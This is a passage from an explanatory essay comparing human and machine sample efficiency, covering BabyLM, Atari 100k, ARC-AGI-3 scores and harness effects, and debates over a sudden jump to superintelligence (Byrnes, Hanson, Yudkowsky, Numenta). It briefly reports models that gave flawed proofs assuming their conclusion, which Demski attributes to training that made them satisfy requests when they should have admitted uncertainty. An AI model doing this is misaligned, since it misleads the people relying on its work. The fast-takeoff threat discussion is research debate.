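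The other gaps are larger. LeCun's cost module was supposed to include built-in drives and a learned estimate of future cost, so that the system could have aims beyond matching a picture. No single image defines a tidy room, for example, because many results are acceptable. The configurator has the hardest job, which is to turn any task into settings for all the other modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes it as the module for executive control, and suggests only that it might work by adjusting the parameters of the others. In the experiments with V-JEPA 2, people did this work by choosing the goal images and deciding how many actions to allow for each.

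## How fast people and machines learn, and from how much data

Even a finished version of LeCun's system, with a working configurator, would have no knowledge until it was trained. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, about as much as a person sees in 170 years of waking life, before it could move a cup. A correct design can take a long time to become useful because it still has to learn from data that its builders can get. People seem to need far less data than machines for most skills. The size of the gap depends on what counts as data, and its importance depends partly on how quickly a machine can process the data.

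### A hundred million words and fifteen trillion tokens

Children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). A child who takes thirteen years to hear that many hears about 21,000 a day. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The ratio is

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 150{,}000$$

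A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the ratio in words is nearer 110,000. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives a smaller gap of three or four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times. The difference comes mainly from the choice of model. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 3,000 times the child's total, and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion, 14,000 times.

Adults take in more text than children, but still far less than Llama 3 was trained on. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 550 million words in fifty years. Adding the 100 million from childhood brings the total to about 650 million, and Llama 3's training data was about 17,000 times as large.

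These ratios compare how much text each learner received. They are only a rough guide to sample efficiency, because Llama 3 and a thirteen-year-old have very different skills.

### What counts as a person's data

A child also doesn't start from nothing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi credits evolution with finding many algorithmic ideas through a long and very rich search. If that search counts as training, a child's training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

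But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is about a thousand times smaller, and it also has to specify the rest of the body. Evolution probably supplied a good learning method and some useful expectations about the world, so its contribution is more like the decades researchers have spent designing networks than like the text used to train them.

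Those expectations, together with what people learn in childhood, save a lot of time. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then redrew it so that ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked like what they were. People finished the game in about two minutes with the original graphics, but needed more than twenty when most of the visual clues were removed. An adult who learns a new game in two minutes is therefore using knowledge that took years to acquire.

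LeCun thinks the comparison should include data from the senses. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, roughly fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model at the time.

Counting bytes overstates how much information children get from sight, because most of the bytes are redundant. A kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next. Blind children miss nearly all of this visual data, and they still learn to speak and reason about as well as other children. So the amount of visual data can't explain how children learn language from so few words. Touch, movement and the ability to try things out may matter more, because they let a child choose what to learn next.

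A large language model can also discuss far more subjects, such as tax law, organic chemistry and Turkish grammar, while a person usually masters one or two fields. If Llama 3's text covered the specialist knowledge of 1,000 people without overlap, dividing it among them would reduce the ratio of machine to human data from 150,000 to 150, but nobody knows the right number to divide by. Experiments can avoid this question by training machines on as little data as people get and testing what they learn.

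### Two hours of Atari

Researchers have been running this experiment longest on Atari games. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games from the screen and the score. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, while DQN played each for the equivalent of 38 days, about 460 times as long. DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the games.

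In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a much stricter test, now called Atari 100k. It allows 100,000 actions, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. On its scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the tester's score.

| Agent | Median score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (Kaiser and colleagues, 2019) | About 14% | About 44% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | About 110% | About 190% |
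| BBF (2023) | About 92% | About 225% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | About 129% | About 243% |

EfficientZero learns a world model of the game and uses it to plan with Monte Carlo tree search. Its most important new feature was training the model to predict the next frame's representation, much as JEPA does. Without this, the average score fell by about half. BBF got similar results without planning ahead, by using a larger network and partly resetting it from time to time.

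So within six years, programs went from needing hundreds of times as much play as the tester to needing about the same amount, even though they lacked the tester's knowledge of the world. But these are averages, and results varied widely between games. In Breakout, where fast and accurate reactions help, EfficientZero scored over ten times as much as the tester. In Private Eye, which requires a long search for clues, it scored about 100 points and the tester nearly 70,000. The two hours also exclude the many training runs researchers used to develop these agents on the same 26 games.

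### Language from child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge is a similar test for language. Its organisers, who started it in 2023, want both better training methods and models that can help explain how children learn grammar (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the training text to 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. A model may go through its text up to ten times, but the rules don't limit compute (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

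The winning entries in the first challenge outperformed models trained on trillions of words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. This sounds as if the problem were solved, but the tests put a lot of weight on grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares a standard network of the GPT-2 type with a new one, SubSegDeBERTa, which learns for itself how to divide words into pieces. Both had 100 million words. Four of the six tests show what they learned:

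| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 type | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP: which of two sentences is grammatical | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| COMPS: which of two things has a given property | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| EWoK: basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Entity tracking: what is where after several changes | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

The models learned a good deal of grammar but hardly anything about the world. A thirteen-year-old who has heard the same number of words would find most of the last three tests easy. This gives some support to LeCun's argument about the senses, at least as it applies to knowledge. But these networks are small, and a larger one might learn more from the same text.

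Demski says that BabyLM was the main thing that changed his mind about data. In the debate, Tsvi cited the models' need for huge amounts of data as one sign that they lack important ideas. Demski replied that transformers had reached the level of GPT-2 on a human amount of text, with a few changes to the architecture and more passes through the data. He therefore expects companies to use such methods once they run short of text. His reply is fair for grammar, but GPT-2 is a low standard, and the near-random scores on world knowledge suggest that these methods don't yet make up for the knowledge lost by training on less text.

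Some improvements come from learning more from each sentence. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training program changed which words were hidden as the model improved. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, report that that challenge's overall winner also had to predict each character's pronunciation, which children hear but the written character often doesn't show.

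Larger experiments support the same conclusion. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition eventually added nothing. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford tested how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. To discourage memorising, they penalised large parameters about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that this could match the usual method with about a fifth of the data. That would help a company that is running out of text, but it would reduce a ratio of 150,000 only to 30,000.

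### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize includes sample efficiency in its definition of AGI, which it describes as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025 with grid puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. A team from NVIDIA won that year's competition with a score of 24%, using a small model trained on artificial puzzles and then on the test puzzles' own examples. Large commercial models, which can use far more compute, improved faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% two months later.

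These scores may be a weaker measure of learning from a few examples than they seem. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so that no test puzzle is really new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third benchmark, gives some evidence of this. Gemini 3 received a puzzle as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, but in its reasoning it referred to the number 3 as green, the colour ARC uses for 3. Training on similar puzzles can also help a very small model. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC data, for about four hours on one chip. The company reports that it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

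ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the level's score is

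$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In this invented example, the agent solves four of five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
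| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not solved | 0% |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 out of 15, so the agent scores 32% for the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, however long the agent takes to choose them. The benchmark therefore measures sample efficiency but not learning time.

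ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public, ten per game, and says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each game. This does not mean that a typical person finishes all of them. For each level, the baseline is the median result among people who completed it, which leaves out those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

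When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that StochasticGoose, a small network trained by reinforcement learning, had scored 12.58% on the preview games in an earlier trial. It learned which actions would change the picture and tried those. The two scores come from different games, but they suggest that the large models were hardly learning from what happened as they played.

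### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet, and 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. The model's parameters were the same both times, but the second harness let it retain much more information.

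OpenAI had studied the effect of memory in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only its past moves and the brief notes it had written. If the model had worked out that clicking a red cell turns a wall but had not written this down, it had to work it out again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

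ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

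TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games, because Sol used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's own test and reached only 38.3%, on games easier than the semi-private ones, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from the model.

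The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it treats every company's model alike. The second harness seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember their own thoughts. With the second harness and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines, but it thinks a frontier model that understands how a game works now generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

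Astra's notes partly show how it does this. It recorded the positions of objects and the rules that governed them in a shorthand of its own, then planned its moves in the same shorthand. This efficiency required a lot of computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

This is the best evidence so far that a trained model can learn something new from as little experience as a person needs. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and stresses that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar games OpenAI used in training.

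### Twenty years of experience in 73 days

A machine can have poor sample efficiency and still learn quickly. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, says that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of play against itself after first learning from recorded human games. Assuming that a professional player has practised for 23 years, a very generous estimate, the essay concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The 60,000 years are probably the total for many versions of the program that trained against one another. DeepMind reported up to 200 years for each version of an earlier AlphaStar. People need much less practice by either figure, but AlphaStar's final training took 44 days of real time.

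EfficientZero has the opposite profile. It gets by with two hours of play, but needs several times that long to train on them.

The calculation is simple when a computer can speed up all the experience. A skill that takes twenty years of experience takes 0.2 years, or 73 days, at 100 times normal speed. If some of the experience has to happen in real time, the total is

$$T = E\left(f + \frac{1-f}{s}\right)$$

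where *E* is the experience needed, *f* the share that must happen in real time and *s* the speed of the rest. With *E* = 20 years, *f* = 0.1 and *s* = 100, the real-time part takes 2 years and the rest 0.18 years, so the learner needs about two years and two months. Making the fast part ten times faster still would save only 59 days. Reducing the real-time share from a tenth to a hundredth would bring the total down to 145 days.

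Parallel copies can shorten the real-time part. If ten robots split two years of practice equally and pool what they learn, they finish in 73 days. Google did this in 2016, when up to 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to grasp objects in two months. One arm would have needed more than two years. But copies can't shorten a process whose steps have to happen in order. A thousand robots on a thousand farms can observe a thousand harvests in one year, but they need ten years to learn what ten successive crops do to the same field.

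Simulation reduces the amount of practice that must happen in real time. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block using about 100 years of simulated practice, which took 50 hours to run. The simulator could not reproduce friction and weight exactly, so OpenAI varied them at random, and the hand learned movements that worked under many conditions, including the real ones. This method works when people know roughly how the real situation can vary. It is much harder to simulate how a patient responds to a new drug or how a customer reacts to bad news, because a simulator accurate enough to teach the skill would already contain most of what the machine is supposed to learn.

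Text avoids the problem because it records experience that other people have already had. A person reading Llama 3's training text at 250 words a minute, without a break, would need more than 80,000 years to finish, while the model got through it in months.

### Learning in a prompt and learning that lasts

Astra learned each ARC game without any change to its parameters, using only its context, the text and images it can draw on at one time. This *in-context learning* is fast, but what the system learns is lost when the conversation ends unless it is saved. In *continual learning*, which Altman said GPT-5 lacked, a system keeps learning while in use and retains what it has learned.

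The obvious method is to keep training the network after its release, but new training tends to damage old skills. Take a unit that outputs the weighted sum of its two inputs, with weights of 1 and 1. For an old task with inputs 1 and 1, it correctly outputs 2. A new task has inputs 1 and 0 and should give 3. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 3, and the unit then outputs 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training would have to include the old task to find them. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this *catastrophic forgetting* in a small network. They taught it to add one to a number and then to add two, and it lost the first skill while learning the second.

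Developers can mix old examples into the new training, or train a small set of extra parameters and leave the rest unchanged. Both methods help, but a company with millions of users also has to decide what the model should learn from them, so that it doesn't pick up falsehoods or a customer's secrets.

The usual alternative is to let the model keep notes. If a worker reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens, a context of a million tokens fills up in 37 days. After that, the system has to summarise or look things up. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away at his first mistake and giving written advice to the next student, who has never played and could not learn to from notes alone, however good they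 were.

The ARC results count against Patel's comparison when a skill consists of explicit rules, because Astra did well on many levels by writing the rules down. Even its lower score, 62.7%, came from a harness that made it rely on its own notes. But the human testers' sessions lasted only minutes, and the benchmark doesn't show whether a model can keep improving at a job for a year.

### One training run for every copy

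*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from very little new data, and argues that a large collection of slowly learned skills is no substitute. More computing can't make up for slow learning, it argues, because the data for many skills do not exist. Few recordings of psychotherapy or private negotiations are available, and there may be no videos of somebody using an obscure factory tool. Skills also change. Some top StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the same few hundred opponents kept meeting it and learned how to beat it, while it learned nothing from them. For reasons like these, the essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000.

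The usual reply is that a machine has to learn a skill only once. Suppose a person needs five years to learn a profession and a machine needs 2,500 times as much experience, or 12,500 years. If a million copies then use the skill, each copy's share of that experience is less than five days. Human workers can't share their training like this, because every new doctor has to go through medical school. By this reasoning, a very inefficient learner can still be the cheapest way to do the work.

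The reply is convincing for common skills with plenty of data, such as programming, but weaker for rare ones. If only 100 copies needed the same skill, each one's share would be 125 years, and nobody would pay for it. Rare knowledge, such as how one particular office handles complaints, makes up a large part of most jobs. Dividing the total among copies also doesn't create data that nobody has collected.

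So the dispute depends largely on whether a model that learned slowly in training can then learn quickly in use. The essay assumed that it could not, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against that, at least for small games. The essay also claimed that language models had never produced a correct new idea, which the results on unpublished mathematics have since contradicted. There are also early signs of transfer to physical skills. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better than its earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On one benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most systems built for the purpose. These are a company's claims about its own product, but if they are accurate, a general model may need much less data for each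 new skill than AlphaStar did.

A person's fast learning also depends on slow preparation, through evolution and then childhood, so a model's slow training does not by itself rule out fast learning afterwards. Unlike people, current models mostly lack a way to turn each month's experience into lasting skill.

In the debate with Tsvi, Demski argues that models could keep basic weaknesses and still become good enough at AI research to take over fixing them. Better sample efficiency is a fairly suitable target for such research, because a program can measure how much data a new training method needs to reach a given loss. But checking whether a gain in a small model holds for a large one would still take a full training run, which can last months.

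## Whether one missing algorithm would bring sudden progress

Checking a new training method at full scale takes months because current methods need so much data and compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects somebody will eventually find a method that needs far less of both. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a method could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. By superintelligence he means a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, local jump in AI ability.) Unlike Goertzel and Voss, Byrnes doesn't claim to have the recipe. He hopes nobody finds it soon, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe.

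### A recipe that fits in the genome

Byrnes's first premise is that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists, because the brain runs one. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as running more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is small. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and the same brain design later produced farming, science and rockets without modification. A person who tries an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without needing a research project first.

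His second premise is that language models lack this algorithm and will never reach AGI, whatever developers add to them. As a test he suggests founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He states this premise as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay.

The third premise is about compute. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and Byrnes expects the new method to reach human level with a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10^22. He thinks one gaming graphics card could run the resulting system, and could train it over many months, though he expects researchers to use about ten H100 data-centre chips. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so ten could do up to 1.2 × 10^22 in two weeks. His figures for compute, hardware and training time are therefore reasonably consistent.

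Byrnes's figures are low for a brain, however. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. Twenty years at that rate comes to 6 × 10^23 operations, about thirty times Byrnes's figure. Carlsmith thought anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second was plausible, so Byrnes's figure could be right, or it could be up to about 3,000 times too low.

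The argument predicts sudden progress because of its fourth premise. Byrnes expects that once the new method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that starts from language models, implies millions of person-years for the same stage. Goertzel wanted 165 person-years just to reach the level of a toddler, though Byrnes starts counting much later, after most of the hard work.

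Byrnes expects so little work because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would start with nothing and build up its abilities, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without one to copy, which no imitator could do. Byrnes argues that any obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also have stopped such a system from becoming useful at all. Once it was useful, its builders could give it more neurons, run it faster and let copies pool what they learn.

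The two weeks of training also depend on how fast the system can gather experience. Fitting twenty years of experience into two weeks requires a speed-up of about 520-fold, while Byrnes assumes "100+-fold". If even 0.2% of the experience had to happen in real time, that part alone would take two weeks, unless parallel copies could split it.

### What the first clumsy version could do

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely come from a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made years earlier. He gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to mathematics, where a proof that looks short and elegant in hindsight can take decades to find.

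In a reply, a reader accepts that a new kind of algorithm may appear but expects a slower transition. The first version would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Someone would then train it on a huge cluster, or combine it with a language model, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reader adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development, since a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet they took many years to develop.

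A reader of Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero estimates that in Go, ten times the compute raised such a program by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled player to far beyond the best is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, so it would take between 24 and 560 times the compute. For AI matching top human experts more generally, the reader expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take about 38,000 times the compute.

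Even this would not slow progress much if Byrnes is right about the starting point. Multiplying 2 × 10^22 by 38,000 gives about 38 times the compute that trained GPT-4, which the largest companies can afford. If the first human-level version instead needed GPT-4's full compute, the same 38,000-fold increase would be far beyond anybody's budget, and progress would require better algorithms or more chips. So the disagreement depends heavily on how efficient the first working version is, and the existence of the brain shows only that an efficient version is possible.

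### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated much of this before anyone had built a large language model, first in late 2008 on a blog they both wrote for, and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He thought a few deep insights into the design of minds would make most of the difference. He pointed out that a human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have been to the moon. He also argued that an AI, unlike a brain, could redesign itself, so each improvement might help it find the next. Byrnes expects a jump even without this self-improvement, since he thinks an AI good enough to do the research it requires would already be past the critical stage.

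Hanson thought that human success came largely from sharing and accumulating innovations. He thought a capable AI would likewise need a great deal of content and many modest tools, most of which no single team would produce. This is why he admired Cyc. He also expected the world economy to double in weeks or months once machines could replace people, but he thought the gains would spread across many firms that traded with each other. His historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart had hoped that people would use better computer tools to build even better ones. His group's tools were very good, but the group didn't pull far ahead of everyone else.

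| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system capable? | A few deep insights | Much content, many tools | One short design, trained on trillions of words |
| Does it need human content? | Not much | Yes, some of it written in by hand | Yes, but it learns the content from text |
| How much hardware? | Perhaps a home computer of 2008 | Better hardware matters a lot | Large data centres for training |
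| Who gets ahead? | One project | Many firms that trade parts | Several firms close together, which mostly train their own models |

Readers on both sides say language models support their view. Yudkowsky's readers point out that a transformer's code is short, that GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2, and that one network now does work that Hanson expected to require separate tools. Hanson's readers answer that this success came from applying old methods, with far more computing power, to content that people had written. They also cite Sam Altman, who described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements.

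Language models count most clearly against Yudkowsky's views on hardware and human content, and against Hanson's on hand-written knowledge and specialised tools. The main disagreement is about what happens once an AI can do most of the research on its successors, and that has not yet been tested. The narrow gaps between leading companies fit Hanson's view better so far, but Yudkowsky expected the jump to come later, from a stronger system than today's.

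### Many small improvements or one large one

Researchers can partly measure whether progress comes from a few insights or many by comparing how much compute new and old methods need to reach the same loss. An earlier estimate was that compute efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by removing the main innovations from small models. Those innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and the team estimated that others in the literature contributed another factor of less than 10. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

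They found that most of the rest came from innovations whose advantage grows with compute, above all the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10^18 operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in operations. At 10^24 operations, it is 128 times as efficient. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, suggests that much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from larger training runs.

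A single insight can account for most of a decade's gains, as Yudkowsky would expect, but getting the full gain takes a lot of compute. A researcher with a small computer might see only a twofold gain and overlook the insight. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about an eleventh as many chip-hours to train as Meta's Llama 3.1, and on less powerful chips. Its most effective innovations still worked best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that this dependence on scale can support an argument for or against a runaway improvement in AI software, depending on one's other assumptions.

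Byrnes rejects the comparison with language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Byrnes thinks the popular picture of many improvements adding up over the years is somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he attributes it to language models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. If he is right, the record of language models is weak evidence of how fast his predicted method would improve. But he then has no comparable record to support the figure of 30 person-years.

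### Numenta and the cortex

The closest thing to a test of Byrnes's first premise began twenty years earlier. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld computer company Palm, published *On Intelligence* with the science writer Sandra Blakeslee in 2004. Following the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, he argued that every part of the cortex runs the same algorithm, which stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. He concluded that engineers could build intelligent machines by working out that algorithm and copying it. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to do this.

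Numenta called its method hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). In the later version, each input, such as a letter, activates a small group of columns, each containing several cells. A cell learns which other cells tend to be active just before it, and gets ready to fire when it recognises that pattern. If its column then receives input, the cell fires first and silences its neighbours. Suppose the network has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter C activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them, so the network can predict D in the first case and Y in the second. The network learns continuously, without backpropagation.

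In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins tested HTM by having it predict demand for taxis in New York two and a half hours ahead. It was about as accurate as an LSTM and adapted faster when they changed the daily pattern. Numenta also created a benchmark for detecting unusual events in streams of data, such as signs that a server is about to fail. HTM scored about 70 on a scale where a perfect detector would get 100, and an outsider's entry came within a point of it. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later criticised the benchmark's labels, which left out several events in the taxi data that seemed as unusual as the labelled ones.

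These were respectable results on narrow problems, but they did not extend to language or ordinary photographs, where deep learning was advancing quickly. Numenta itself began to use standard deep networks, applying one idea from the cortex, that only a few cells are active at a time. By 2023 it was selling software that ran language models more efficiently on ordinary processors.

Hawkins had meanwhile revised the theory. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he proposed that each of about 150,000 cortical columns learns complete models of objects by recording which features lie at which locations, and that the columns vote on what they are sensing. The Thousand Brains Project, which started at Numenta in 2024, is turning this into an open-source program called Monty. In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. Monty moved a small sensor over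 each object to identify it and its orientation. Letting several modules vote made recognition faster. Monty could also learn objects one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, using much less computation than the deep networks it was compared with.

Monty's ability to learn without forgetting is an advantage over language models. But Leadholm and colleagues describe Monty as at an early stage, and recognising a mug by touch is a small part of what a cortex does. After two decades, Hawkins's approach has produced good object recognition in simulation, but not yet language or long-term planning.

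Numenta's results would not surprise Byrnes, who writes that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict each other and that the simulations based on them are "unimpressive toy models". He argues that a correct and complete theory would give a simulation that could do everything the cortex does, so Numenta's results don't refute the claim that such an algorithm exists. But they do weaken his expectation that once people understand the brain's method in outline, they will quickly fill in the details from some 100,000 neuroscience papers. Hawkins believed he had an outline, and he had access to much the same literature. If his outline was wrong, nobody could easily tell from the papers, and a future team may have the same trouble.

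Alternatively, researchers may already have found a large part of the simple core, which needed data centres to become useful. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

### Missing ideas and unlimited retries

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in the debate about short timelines, doubts that only one idea is missing. He thinks a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that people have found few of the ones evolution found. He also thinks the success of language models is weak evidence that they contain the rest, because they can copy ideas from text. A child largely works out what a chair is and then learns the word for it, but a model gets the concept and the word from people who already had them. Benson-Tilsen takes general intelligence to be the ability to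 come up with ideas independently, even if someone else had them first.

Demski accepts part of this. He found that models explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, very well but made basic mistakes when he asked for an unusual application. Their proofs of new theorems often assumed what they were supposed to prove. He suspected that training had taught them to satisfy a request when they should have admitted uncertainty. The models' later success on unpublished mathematics problems supports his view that this weakness was fixable, though people still chose the problems and stated them exactly.

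His main reason for expecting rapid progress is that companies have changed the recipe when they needed to. Text prediction limits a model to roughly what people can write. Human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer, and checkable tasks raise it again, to what a computer can verify. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used human feedback, in November 2022 and its first reasoning model, which was trained on checkable tasks, 22 months later.

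In an earlier discussion, Mateusz compared this reasoning to whack-a-mole, because Demski could propose a fix for every weakness that anyone named but should still expect others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable have "infinite retries". A company whose training method fails loses money and can try again, whereas a failed safety measure on a superintelligent system might kill everyone.

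The reply is correct but incomplete, and Turing made a similar point about his child machine. Each attempt takes time, and a failure helps only if it reveals something about its cause. Goertzel had trouble learning from failures because a partial system may perform badly whether or not the full design is sound. Unlimited attempts imply that progress will continue, but not when it will lead to general AI.

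Demski also expects AI to take over the search before people have found everything. The table below assumes that researchers need a certain number of further changes, one after another, and that the first takes 22 months.

| Changes still needed | No speed-up | Each makes the next 3% quicker | Each makes the next 30% quicker |
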